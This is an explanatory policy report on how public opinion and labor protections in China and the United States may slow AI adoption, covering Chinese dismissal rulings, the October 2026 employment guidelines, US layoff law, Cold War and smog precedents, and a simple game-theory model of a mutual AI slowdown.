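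The two explanations overlap, because a government whose legitimacy depends on its performance worries about unemployment partly out of fear of the public's reaction. Public anger probably has the most influence on the timing and target of concessions, and economic concerns on the general direction of policy. Under the October 2026 guidelines, local governments are supposed to be careful about deploying AI in labor-intensive industries. This fits either explanation, since those industries employ the most people who could lose work and the most who could protest together.

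Anger can influence the Chinese government without being widespread. Most Chinese respondents tell pollsters that they like AI, and the drivers in Wuhan were a small minority even there. They got a response because their complaint was easy to understand, had an obvious target and could have spread to millions of other drivers. Graduates whom companies quietly stop hiring have no obvious target. A new AI model also doesn't cause this kind of anger while a company is still training it, so public pressure in China mainly affects diffusion and hardly affects frontier development.

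## What have the two governments done for workers displaced by AI?

China has made it more expensive for companies to dismiss workers whom AI has replaced, and in October 2026 it told officials to consider job losses when they review some AI projects. The United States has enacted few of the many measures it has debated. An American employer can usually replace a worker with software without giving a reason or paying severance.

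### AI Plus and its clause on jobs

The State Council, China's cabinet, set out AI Plus in *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), which it sent to every province and ministry. The plan's best-known targets are 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In the Chinese text, both percentages refer to the use of "new-generation smart terminals, AI agents and other applications", although Scanlon describes the first as adoption across key sectors. If phones with AI assistants count as smart terminals, China could get close to its targets without replacing many workers. Factories are much further behind. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that just over 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) had adopted any AI by the end of 2025.

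The plan also tells officials to strengthen assessments of the risk AI applications pose to employment, and to steer resources toward uses that create jobs. Sheehan expected the assessments to come to nothing, but within a few months a standards body had issued guidance for conducting them. The guidance is general and voluntary. Chinese regulators often start this way. They first required labels on AI-generated content in 2021, barely enforced the rule, and didn't settle the details until the fall of 2025.

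### The case of Liu

In July 2009 a man surnamed Liu joined a technology company in Beijing, where he collected map data by hand. In early 2024 the company switched to automated collection using AI and abolished his department. It dismissed him that December.

The company relied on Article 40(3) of China's Labor Contract Law, which lets an employer end a contract if a "material change in objective circumstances" has made it impossible to perform and the employer has tried and failed to agree on a new one with the worker. The employer must then pay severance of one month's wages per year of service and give either 30 days' notice or an extra month's wages.

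An arbitration panel ruled the dismissal unlawful, and two courts agreed. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), a change in objective circumstances has to be something the employer could neither foresee nor control, which can include natural disasters and changes in the law. Adopting AI didn't qualify because the company had chosen to do it. L&E Global's *China* (2026), a bulletin from an alliance of employment law firms, adds that the appeal court considered technological change a normal business risk that the company should have foreseen. The company also couldn't show that it had discussed a new contract with Liu.

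Unlawful dismissal doubles the severance. Stephen G. reports that the company had to pay 791,815 yuan, or about $114,000. Liu had worked there for just under fifteen and a half years, so the award implies a salary of about 25,500 yuan a month. A lawful dismissal would have cost the company roughly 420,000 yuan, including the extra month's pay, which is about 370,000 yuan less.

The law also lets workers ask for their job back, but that is hard to arrange when the job no longer exists. In practice, the ruling makes employers pay for replacing a worker with AI but doesn't prevent them from doing it.

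Employers can still lawfully replace workers with AI. Taylor Wessing points out that they can negotiate a departure or use Article 41, which permits larger layoffs for reasons that include "major technological innovation". Article 41 applies to cuts of at least 20 people or 10% of the workforce. The company must first try changing contracts, then explain its plans to the union or staff 30 days ahead and report them to the labor authorities. If it follows this procedure, it owes only ordinary severance, even for replacing 200 workers, whereas it may owe double for replacing a single map-data collector.

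### What other courts decided

Employers lost three similar cases, reported in the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), *Workers' Daily*'s *公司以“AI替岗”裁员违法吗？* (2026) and the Yantai news site Shuimu's *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工* (2026). L&E Global describes a Shanghai case that the employer won. It concerned business-management software introduced in 2016 but raised the same legal question.

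| City | Job | What the employer offered instead | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Map data collector | Nothing that it could prove | Unlawful |
| Hangzhou | Quality supervisor for AI models | A lower post, with pay cut from 25,000 to 15,000 yuan a month | Unlawful |
| Guangzhou | Graphic designer | Another design job, in a conversation it could not prove | Unlawful |
| Yantai | Cashier | Nothing, having already judged the worker unsuitable for its vacancies | Unlawful |
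| Shanghai | Data analyst | A store management post at the same rank and pay, with training | Lawful |

The Shanghai company was the only one that made a fair offer. Even with that offer, it might have lost in Beijing, where the judges held that adopting AI was not a material change. The Shanghai court held that abolishing a job because of new software could be one. L&E Global concludes that Shanghai is slightly more lenient than other regions.

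Chen Shiyuan, the judge who handled the Guangzhou case, told *Workers' Daily* that no single answer fits every job. A court has to ask whether the employer was unable to resist, foresee or control AI's takeover of that job in that industry. As AI improves, more employers may be able to argue that they couldn't resist it, but fewer will be able to argue that they couldn't foresee it. An employer that hires a graphic designer in 2026, for example, can't plausibly claim that image generators were unforeseeable.

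Beijing's labor bureau published Liu's case on December 26, 2025, as one of ten model cases for the year. Chinese judges and arbitrators use model cases as guidance, but a case from a city's labor bureau doesn't legally bind them, even in that city. Scanlon's comparison to *stare decisis*, the American rule that courts follow earlier decisions, is therefore too strong. A Beijing lawyer told Stephen G. that the decision would serve as a local reference and could influence other provinces, particularly in the north. Yantai is in a northern province, but the judges in the Yantai ruling put more weight on whether the finance department still had work for the cashier.

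Workers have to enforce these rules themselves by filing for arbitration. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, many users said that most people wouldn't bother, partly because a record of arbitration could hurt their chances of finding another job. Sheehan had the same impression from working at Chinese companies, but a friend told him that workers often bring such cases and win.

Companies can also avoid dismissals by letting short contracts expire, hiring through agencies, or not replacing people who leave. Many of China's 200 million gig workers, including drivers like those in the Wuhan robotaxi dispute, have no employment contract for a company to break.

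### The October guidelines

The General Office of China's State Council published guidelines on AI and employment on October 23, 2026, dated October 16. They contain 18 tasks in six areas: creating jobs with AI, adopting it in ways that preserve jobs, training workers, improving employment services, protecting workers' rights and social security, and monitoring the risks. The guidelines are addressed to provincial governments and ministries (*国务院办公厅发文*, 2026, full text on the news site ifeng). Officials are supposed to carry them out, but workers can't sue an employer for ignoring them.

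The wording ranges from instructions to suggestions:

| Measure | Who has to act | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Assess job risks when reviewing AI projects that need market-access approval and could cause large job losses | Government reviewers | Instruction |
| Assess job risks of other AI projects | Government departments | Instruction, "in light of actual conditions" |
| Control the scope, intensity and pace of AI in labor-intensive industries | Government | Instruction, with no limits or list of industries |
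| Pay unemployment insurance on time and in full | Government | Instruction, for people who already qualify |
| Offer displaced workers career advice, training and help finding jobs | Government | Instruction, under existing eligibility rules |
| Prepare plans for large-scale unemployment caused by AI | Government | Instruction |
| Warn affected workers in advance and help them change jobs | Companies | Encouragement |

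The first measure could have the most effect on diffusion, because it applies where companies already need the government's permission. A robotaxi service that wants to enter a new city is a likely example. However, the guidelines don't define a large job loss or require reviewers to reject a project that would cause one. Reviewers only have to assess the risk, and the departments involved have to help the workers find new jobs.

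Controlling the pace of AI in labor-intensive industries continues an earlier policy. Huang reports in *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs* that the State Council's employment plan for 2026 to 2030 also gave priority to stable employment in those industries. The new guidelines add that AI should be used first in dangerous jobs and jobs that employers struggle to fill.

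The guidelines leave out some of the bolder proposals. Liu Qingfeng, who runs the AI company iFlytek and sits in China's legislature, had called in 2025 for a grace period of 6 to 12 months before AI layoffs and an insurance fund for people who lose work to AI. The guidelines only encourage companies to "explore" an "unemployment buffer period", with no minimum length, and don't include the fund. Lü Guoquan, a senior official in the state trade union federation, had pointed to rules abroad that China might copy. One would stop a company from replacing more than 30% of the workers in a single position, and another would levy an extra tax of 0.5% to 3% to pay for unemployment benefits. The guidelines include neither.

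The promise to pay unemployment insurance in full doesn't help people who aren't insured. According to official figures, about 246 million people had unemployment insurance at the end of 2024, roughly a third of all workers. Migrant and gig workers are among the least likely to have it. The guidelines encourage gig workers to join the urban pension system and would extend pilot schemes that insure them against injuries at work, but neither measure replaces the income a driver loses when customers switch to robotaxis.

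### Why Beijing doesn't want to pay more

Xi Jinping has opposed a generous welfare state for years. In a 2021 speech he blamed welfare spending in Latin America for creating "a group of lazy people with unearned incomes" and warned against "the idleness-breeding trap of welfarism". Sheehan notes that some of Xi's objections are practical, since governments can promise more than they can afford, but thinks a stronger ideological conviction is also behind them. Helping workers retrain fits these views better than paying them while they are out of work.

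In February 2026, Cai Fang, one of China's best-known labor economists, argued that AI would eventually match or exceed human intelligence and increasingly replace human work. He recommended that the government increase social spending, consider universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), and subsidize work that machines can't make much more productive, such as the performing arts.

Yicai's *国办发文定调！* (2026) reports that by October, Cai thought China may be in a brief quiet period before AI has larger effects on jobs, and should use it to prepare. He also argues that it is becoming harder to tell whether someone is out of work for personal reasons or because of changes in the whole economy. This is a good argument for universal support, because a program only for workers displaced by AI would have to identify them, and American attempts to count AI layoffs show how difficult that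 is.

The cost is a serious objection. Between 2016 and 2020 the central government committed 100 billion yuan to help an estimated 1.3 million coal workers losing their jobs, or about 77,000 yuan each. At the same rate, helping the 70 million people in the *Workers' Daily* warning would cost about 5.4 trillion yuan, nearly 4% of a year's economic output. Local governments were supposed to match the money for coal workers, and many now struggle to pay their own staff.

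Companies can pay for some of it instead, which makes the dismissal rulings attractive to a government short of money. Sheehan guesses that officials see the rulings as a way to slow the transition and gain time. But OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) notes that weak profits and rising costs are giving businesses more reason to cut jobs, so they will probably face more pressure to find ways around the rules.

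### American rules on layoffs

In 49 states the default is employment at will, which means an employer can dismiss someone for any reason except those the law forbids, such as race or union activity. Montana requires good cause after a probationary period. No federal law requires severance pay. An American in Liu's position could lose his job the same day and receive only what his contract or the company's policy provides.

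The main federal rule on layoffs is the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988. Companies with at least 100 employees must give 60 days' notice before closing a site or making a mass layoff, which usually means at least 50 people and a third of the staff at one location. A company that gives no notice can owe each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits. Companies don't have to say why they are cutting the jobs, and a company that replaces people gradually can stay below the threshold.

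In March 2025, New York became the first state to ask about AI on its layoff notice form, with a question about whether automation or other new technology was a cause. About a year later, Bloomberg reported that none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices had said yes. Companies may impress investors by crediting AI, but doing so on a government form brings only bad publicity, which apparently discourages honest answers.

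A federal bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require much more. Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in November 2025. Large companies and federal agencies would have to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had decided not to fill. The vacancy figures would be especially useful because layoff counts miss those lost openings. But companies would still have to decide for themselves what AI had caused, and the bill would not make layoffs more expensive. Like other unfinished bills, it will expire in early January.

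### Retraining, taxes and state laws

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the Labor Department to use existing funds to retrain workers displaced by AI. Congress has also expanded Pell Grants, the main federal grants for low-income students, to cover job-training courses as short as eight weeks from July 2026. These grants aren't limited to people who have lost their jobs. Congress let the main program for workers displaced by foreign trade close to new applicants in 2022, and it hasn't created a similar one for workers displaced by AI.

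The evidence for retraining is discouraging. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2017), a large randomized study for the Labor Department, found that career counseling raised people's earnings, but adding money for training did not raise them further within 30 months. Training may take longer than that to raise earnings. Even so, both governments are relying heavily on retraining, though its benefits have been hard to find and neither government knows which skills will still be valuable in five years.

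Proposals to tax automation have made no progress in Congress. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed a fund that AI companies would pay for, to support workers and infrastructure. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share of AI's gains, but neither this nor the senators' plans have been adopted.

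Current US tax law favors replacing workers with machines. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), estimated that the United States taxed labor at an effective rate of 25% or more, but equipment and software at about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. In 2025 Congress made permanent a rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment immediately. A machine can therefore cost a company less than a clerk even when it does the work no better.

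States have protected a few specific groups. A 2024 New York law limits state agencies' use of automated systems to displace their employees. In August 2025, Illinois barred AI from providing therapy, which protects patients and keeps the work for licensed professionals. Broader rules have been harder to enact. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or fire people, though it would not have stopped a human manager from replacing a worker with AI.

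Some American workers get stronger protection from their unions. East Coast and Gulf Coast dockworkers won a contract that keeps fully automated terminals out of their ports until 2030. But only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and membership is rare among office workers in private companies, whose jobs are among the most exposed to AI.

### How much more does it cost to replace a worker in China?

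| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing one worker whom AI has replaced | Usually double severance, if the worker files a claim and wins | No severance required |
| Large layoffs | Ordinary severance and 30 days' consultation | 60 days' notice, no severance required |
| Who enforces the rules | Mostly the worker, through arbitration | Mostly the worker, through the courts |
| Government review of job losses before AI projects start | For some projects, since October 2026 | None at federal level |

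China's rules cost companies more than American rules do, but the difference is smaller than headlines about a ban on AI layoffs suggest. The penalty for unlawful dismissal is an extra month's pay for each year of service, or about 8% of the worker's total earnings at the company. In the Guangzhou case, the extra payment was about 35,000 yuan, a little more than four months of the designer's pay. If AI could do all of the designer's work cheaply, the company would recover this in less than half a year. The penalty matters more for older workers with long service, and for companies that aren't yet sure the technology works.

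### Does protecting workers slow automation?

Dismissal protection makes replacing existing staff more expensive, which should slow automation. But it also makes hiring riskier, because an employer may later have to pay to dismiss the new employee, so some employers will buy software instead.

From the 1970s to the 1990s, judges in many American states adopted exceptions to employment at will at different times, which let researchers compare the effects of job protection across states. *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (2006), by David Autor, John Donohue and Stewart Schwab, found that one exception reduced employment rates by 0.8% to 1.7%. The early losses were greatest among women, the young and the less educated. *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (2007), by Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler, found that under a different exception, companies hired and fired less,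 while factories invested more in equipment per worker. This suggests that protection can encourage some kinds of automation.

Other evidence points toward slower adoption. *Employment Protection, Technology Choice, and Worker Allocation* (2016), by Eric Bartelsman, Pieter Gautier and Joris de Wind, found that industries using risky new technology were smaller in countries with strict dismissal rules. Companies have less reason to try an experiment if it would be expensive to undo when it fails, and many AI projects are still experiments of this kind.

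Research on China is less direct. *Labor Costs and the Adoption of Robots in China* (Haichao Fan, Yichuan Hu and Lixin Tang, 2021) found that manufacturers were more likely to buy robots after the minimum wage rose. Minimum wages raise the cost of every hour worked, while the AI rulings only raise the cost of some dismissals, so the rulings probably have a weaker effect. None of these studies covered the kind of AI that companies are adopting now.

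Together, the studies suggest that the Chinese rulings will affect who loses out from automation more than how quickly it happens. A company that would have dismissed a 45-year-old cashier may instead keep her until she retires and not replace her. The company avoids an angry employee and an arbitration claim, but graduates have one fewer job to apply for. The project reviews in the October guidelines are a stronger tool for slowing automation, because a regulator can withhold a permit however much money the company would save.

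## Has public opinion slowed a contest between rival states before?

Public pressure has slowed or redirected contests between states, but rarely on its own. During the Cold War, it helped end open-air nuclear tests, push a reluctant American president into arms talks, and stop an American supersonic airliner while Europe and the Soviet Union built theirs. China's campaign against smog in the 2010s shows what Beijing may do when the public wants something that costs industry money, although that campaign did not involve a rival state.

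### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded hydrogen bombs in the atmosphere. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how an American test series in 1954 caused illness and death among Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. In 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bones, began to show up in American wheat and milk. By the end of that year, 77% of Americans wanted to continue the moratorium on testing that the three countries had begun in October 1958.

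No treaty or inspections backed the moratorium on nuclear testing. The Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of August 1961, and the United States and Britain soon followed. Boyer notes that Americans' opposition to testing weakened whenever relations with Moscow got worse, which is when a halt would have been most useful.

A dispute over inspections nearly prevented the treaty. Wittner recounts in *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963* that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three inspections a year, believing that President Kennedy would settle for that. Kennedy then asked for more. The governments avoided the dispute by banning only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. Underground tests, which are harder to tell from earthquakes, stayed legal. The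 Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

Wittner gives much of the credit to Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who helped found SANE, the main American group against testing. Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev and proposed the conciliatory speech of June 1963 that restarted the talks. But both leaders already wanted a treaty after the Cuban missile crisis. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy had to win over "a fearful public" before the Senate voted, so he was evidently not just responding to public pressure.

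Knopf's more modest claim in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018) fits the evidence better. Protests at home and abroad convinced the Eisenhower administration that it had to put nuclear testing first, although the president had preferred other arms control ideas. Protesters had little influence on the terms once serious negotiations began.

The treaty reduced fallout much more than it slowed the arms race. Boyer reports that the United States conducted more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before. That comparison is a little unfair, because the moratorium covered almost three of the earlier years, but weapons development clearly continued. Public attention faded anyway, and the share of Americans who named war as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% in 1965.

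Something similar could happen with AI. If companies paid for their own power plants and built data centers far from towns, they would remove the most visible grievance without slowing work on new models. Verification would be harder than in 1963, though. Satellites can show how much cooling a data center has, as in Epoch AI's study of Huawei's campus, but not whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

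### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, published a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups had been asking for a moratorium by the United States alone, and Forsberg told them that most Americans would support one if it applied to both countries.

Forsberg was right about that. Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that five polls in 1983 found an average of 72% in favor of the freeze and 20% against. In 1982 the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia, and 37 cities and counties, which together held about a third of the American electorate. It won in nine of the states and in all but three of the other places. Nearly a million people joined a rally in New York that June. Many Americans were frightened of nuclear war. In a September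 1981 Gallup poll cited in the Arms Control Association's *Freeze!*, 70% thought it was a real possibility.

President Reagan's White House set up a group of officials from the military, the CIA and other agencies to speak against the nuclear freeze around the country. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the freeze movement, but the FBI did not find that they had. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform and Reagan still won 49 states, so most of the voters who told pollsters they wanted a freeze evidently cared more about something else.

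Knopf found that the Reagan administration had planned to finish a large weapons program before negotiating, but that pressure from the freeze movement made it open talks earlier and speed up work on its own proposals. The talks did not slow the arms race, however. In late 1983 the United States began deploying new missiles in Europe, and Soviet negotiators walked out.

Real cuts came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow in 1985. That August he stopped Soviet nuclear tests for a year and a half, while the United States continued testing. In 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles and to let inspectors watch.

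Historians disagree about how much the protesters contributed to this. Wittner points out that Gorbachev met often with Western peace activists and said his thinking had absorbed their demands. Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, also argues that networks of scientists and physicians influenced Soviet leaders, but acknowledges that many observers consider their influence negligible and credit Reagan. The Soviet Union's economic troubles gave Gorbachev another strong reason to cut military spending. The American movement was fading by the time the cuts began, which fits poorly with Wittner's account. The movement probably deserves credit for the earlier talks and some for Reagan's softer language, but much less for the treaties.

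A mutual pause in frontier AI would resemble the nuclear freeze more than any other case here. Both sides would have to stop, so supporters could deny that they were handing the lead to a rival, and opponents would say that the rival would cheat. But governments owned the warheads and there was no consumer market for them, while an AI pause would have to bind private companies that expect to earn enormous sums from the next model.

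### The American supersonic airliner

In June 1963, Kennedy committed the US government to paying for most of the development of a supersonic airliner. Britain and France had agreed to build Concorde, and the Soviet Union was planning its own, the Tu-144. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter in the 1970s book *Advice and Dissent*, compares this competition to the arms race. American officials seemed to realize that the plane was premature and might harm the environment, but felt that foreign competition left them no choice.

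An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a bang, along a strip tens of miles wide. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration tested public tolerance by exposing Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. At the end, 73% of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with them. Yet more than 15,000 people complained, and almost 5,000 filed claims for broken glass and plaster. As the planned airliner grew from 350,000 to 750,000 pounds, its expected boom at cruising speed rose to about one and a half times the strength of those in the test.

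William Shurcliff, a physicist in Massachusetts, started a league against the sonic boom in 1967 and ran it mostly from home in the evenings. It never had more than a few thousand members, but newspapers printed its maps of the areas where people would hear the booms. In 1969, two reviews that President Nixon had ordered were unfavorable, and one recommended ending the supersonic airliner program. Nixon went ahead, saying that he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport.

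The Senate reversed its position within a year, voting 58 to 22 against cutting the plane's funding in December 1969 and 52 to 41 in favor of cutting it in December 1970. Between those votes, the first Earth Day took place, environmentalists made the plane an election issue, and unemployment rose. A new House rule also put members' names on record when they voted on amendments. In the first such vote on the plane, in March 1971, the House narrowly voted against it, and the Senate did the same six days later. Time's *How the SST Died* reports that Senator Clinton Anderson, who had previously supported the plane, said he switched because his mail had run heavily against it.

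In *The Great Boomdoggle*, Suisman argues that sonic booms were the key to the victory. Cost mattered at least as much to the members of Congress who switched sides. When a researcher wrote to them in 1974, most mentioned the plane's price or more urgent uses for the money, and only a minority mentioned the environment. Economists as different as Milton Friedman and John Kenneth Galbraith had also opposed the plane. Public anger probably made Congress look hard at a bad investment that it had been approving out of habit.

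The rivals kept going. *Supersonic flight*, an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* that March, quoted the New York Times as saying the Russians could proceed because they "can ignore their own public opinion". People now say much the same about China and AI. Ignoring the public gained the Soviet Union very little, since the Tu-144 carried passengers for only about seven months. Concorde flew until 2003, but only the British and French national airlines bought it. An American ban on civilian supersonic flight over land had closed off many of its best potential routes, so American opinion held back the Europeans as well.

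That outcome offers little encouragement to people who want to slow AI. The airliner was a poor product, and the United States lost little by giving it up beyond the roughly 7,500 jobs that HistoryLink attributes to the cancellation. AI already has more than a billion users. The airliner also depended on federal money, so its opponents only had to stop Congress from approving more. AI companies raise their own money, so their opponents need Congress to pass a new law. Concern about jobs, now a reason to slow AI, was a reason to keep building the airliner in 1971, when the head of the main union federation testified for it.

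### China's smog

On January 12, 2013, the air quality monitor at the US embassy in Beijing recorded 755 on a scale designed to end at 500. Smog covered much of northern China that month. In Pew surveys, the share of people in China who considered air pollution a very big problem rose from 31% in 2008 to 47% in 2013.

In September 2013 the State Council ordered the Beijing region to cut its concentration of fine particles by 25% within five years, with smaller cuts around Shanghai and in the Pearl River Delta. Premier Li Keqiang declared war on pollution the following March. Officials closed or moved factories, restricted coal, and held local leaders responsible for the results. Beijing's average concentration fell 35%, from 89.5 micrograms per cubic meter in 2013 to 58 in 2017, according to the city's own figures.

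The government also controlled the discussion. In early 2015, *Under the Dome*, a documentary about smog by the journalist Chai Jing, drew more than 100 million views within days. The environment minister praised it, but censors took it down about a week later. Officials gave way again in December 2017, when they let northern towns burn coal after the campaign's rushed switch to gas left homes and schools without heat.

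Public anger explains only part of this. Beijing had set binding pollution targets in 2006, years before the worst smog, and already wanted to close outdated steel and cement plants. But the sudden urgency in 2013 is hard to explain without the outcry. The government relies on its performance for legitimacy, so it could not easily deny a problem that everyone could see, and its leaders and their children were breathing the same air.

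No rival gained an obvious military or technological advantage while China closed its dirtiest factories. The campaign even helped industries in which China wanted to lead, since Beijing set aside scarce license plates for electric cars. The closest equivalent for AI is in the October 2026 guidelines, which favor using it first in dangerous or hard-to-fill jobs. This would change where AI is adopted first without giving up the race. Job losses from AI are also much harder to see than smog, which an embassy could measure and report every hour.

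### Which conditions mattered?

| Case | Visible harm | Demand | Powerful ally | Checking the rival | Commercial value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | Fallout in food | Stop testing | Kennedy | Possible, except underground | Almost none |
| Nuclear freeze | Fear of war, little daily harm | Both sides stop | Much of Congress, but not Reagan | Easier for missiles than for factories | Almost none, outside defense companies |
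| Supersonic airliner | Noise | Cut the funding | Senators and some of Nixon's advisers | Unnecessary | Doubtful |
| Smog | Dirty air | Clean it up | Premier Li | No rival involved | High for coal and steel, but other industries gained |
| AI | Clear near data centers, slight for frontier development | Several competing ones | Some legislators and company heads | Buildings are visible, their use is not | Very high |

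Four cases cannot show how much each condition contributed, but the freeze suggests that enormous support and a simple demand are not enough. It had both and still failed to become policy. It lacked an ally who could make the decision, while the other three had a president, a majority in Congress or a premier. Visible harm seems to help mainly by winning such allies, but governments may remove the harm people can see and carry on with the rest.

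Verification mattered only when a country made its own restraint depend on its rival's. Congress canceled an airliner that it thought would lose money, and it did not need to inspect Soviet aircraft factories first. Most officials in Washington believe that falling behind in frontier AI would harm the United States, so they are likely to ask for proof that China is slowing down too.

### The cases that nobody remembers

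All four cases are well known because something changed, and choosing such cases makes the public look more powerful than it usually is. President Truman decided to develop the hydrogen bomb in January 1950 after a debate held almost entirely in secret. In 1969 the Senate narrowly approved a missile defense system despite protests. The airliner's opponents had also lost every vote on its funding from 1963 through 1969, so their campaign would have counted as a failure if it had ended that year.

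The people who tell these stories may also be inclined to see success. Knopf took part in the freeze movement as a student, and Wittner ends his account of it with a lesson for today's activists. Knopf (1998) reduces this problem in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* by using a statistical test, and finds that American governments were more likely to seek arms talks when there was more protest. But that result concerns decisions to seek talks, which in Reagan's case came years before any cuts. A fair estimate of how often the public slows a race would have to cover every weapon and technology that most people wanted to restrain, including those that governments built anyway.

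## Could public pressure slow the AI race, or only one side of it?

Public pressure has not yet slowed frontier AI development in either country. If it ever does, it will probably slow the United States first, because Chinese anger about AI is mostly about jobs and is directed at companies that use AI, not those that train new models. How much a US slowdown would help China would depend on how long it lasted and whether Americans still supported it once they saw China catching up.

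### Five views of where pressure leads

Some people hope that public pressure in both countries could lead both to slow down. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter, come closest to this view, because they asked Washington to back an international effort. The idea that ordinary people could push both governments to slow down goes back to the nuclear freeze movement, whose founder expected Americans to support a halt if it also bound the Soviet Union.

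President Trump and many of his allies think pressure would hold back only the United States. *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI is China getting ahead. Trump adviser David Sacks believes any federal regulation will hurt American companies in what could be an existential race. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks called Trump in May to object to an AI executive order Trump was about to sign, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. The Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* makes the same kind of case against state governments, listing New York's data center moratorium among the "misguided regulatory ideas" that could undermine the industry.

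Scanlon thinks Washington misjudges China. She concludes that because China's leaders fear unemployment and protest, its political system may be less capable of widespread, disruptive AI adoption than many Americans assume.

Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that the country that uses AI most widely will win, that people resist using technology they distrust, and that China may therefore be years ahead.

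The most pessimistic view is that fear will speed up the race. People who lose work, or who think their country is in decline, may blame a foreign rival and demand that their government beat it. In *Danger Zone* (2022), Hal Brands and Michael Beckley make a related argument about China, warning that rising powers often become more aggressive when their growth stalls.

### Bargaining abroad and at home

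A mutual slowdown would need political support in both the United States and China. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam called this kind of problem a two-level game. Leaders bargain with each other at one level, and at the other level each leader needs enough support at home to carry out the deal. Putnam called the set of deals that would get that support a win-set. Two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

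The support can come from groups other than voters. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, but not a less formal agreement. Xi Jinping faces no such vote, but he needs officials and companies to cooperate, and he wants to avoid protests.

Public opinion can enlarge or shrink a government's win-set, the range of agreements it could get accepted at home. Americans who want AI to slow down make it easier for a president to sign a mutual slowdown, while those who distrust China make it harder to sign one without inspections. A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully tell the other side that people at home would reject anything less, but if it is too small, no deal is possible.

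Putnam's main example was a 1978 summit in Bonn, where West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise. In each government, some officials already wanted what the other governments asked for, and the summit helped them win the argument. A similar bargain on AI would need Chinese officials who want slower frontier development for their own reasons. Worry about jobs gives Chinese officials a reason to restrict robotaxis but hardly any reason to stop a training run.

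Putnam also pointed out that a leader can refuse a deal that people at home would accept. That is a better description of the United States in 2026 than saying that a deal lacks public support.

### A worked example

A simple game illustrates the effects and limits of domestic pressure. In it, the American and Chinese leaders each choose whether to slow down or race. This table uses invented numbers to show how each leader values the outcomes, with the American score first.

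| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The American leader does better by racing whatever China does, getting 4 points instead of 3 if China slows and 2 instead of 1 if China races. The Chinese leader faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, even though each would get 3 if both slowed.

Now suppose the public punishes a leader who races, with lost votes or with protests, and call the penalty *p*. Racing is then worth 4 − *p* if the rival slows and 2 − *p* if the rival races. Slowing is the better choice in both cases if

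3 > 4 − *p* and 1 > 2 − *p*

Both conditions reduce to *p* > 1, so a leader who faces a penalty above 1 will slow down whatever the rival does.

If only the American leader faces such a penalty, the United States slows and scores 1, while China races and scores 4. This is the outcome Sacks fears. If both leaders face it, both slow and each scores 3. A penalty below 1 doesn't change either leader's choice. With *p* at 0.5, both still race and each scores 1.5, so mild public anger can hurt leaders without slowing either country.

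Voters may also care what the rival is doing. Suppose Americans impose a penalty of 1.5 for racing while China slows, but only 0.5 for racing while China races. If China slows, racing is worth 2.5 to the American leader, less than the 3 from slowing too. If China races, racing is worth 1.5, more than the 1 from slowing alone. The American leader therefore does best by matching China's choice. If the Chinese leader faces no penalty, both countries race and China gains no lead.

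If the Chinese public behaves the same way, two outcomes are stable. Both countries slow down if each trusts the other to do so, and both race if they don't. Inspections could determine which outcome they get. If both sides instead faced a fixed penalty above 1, inspections would be unnecessary.

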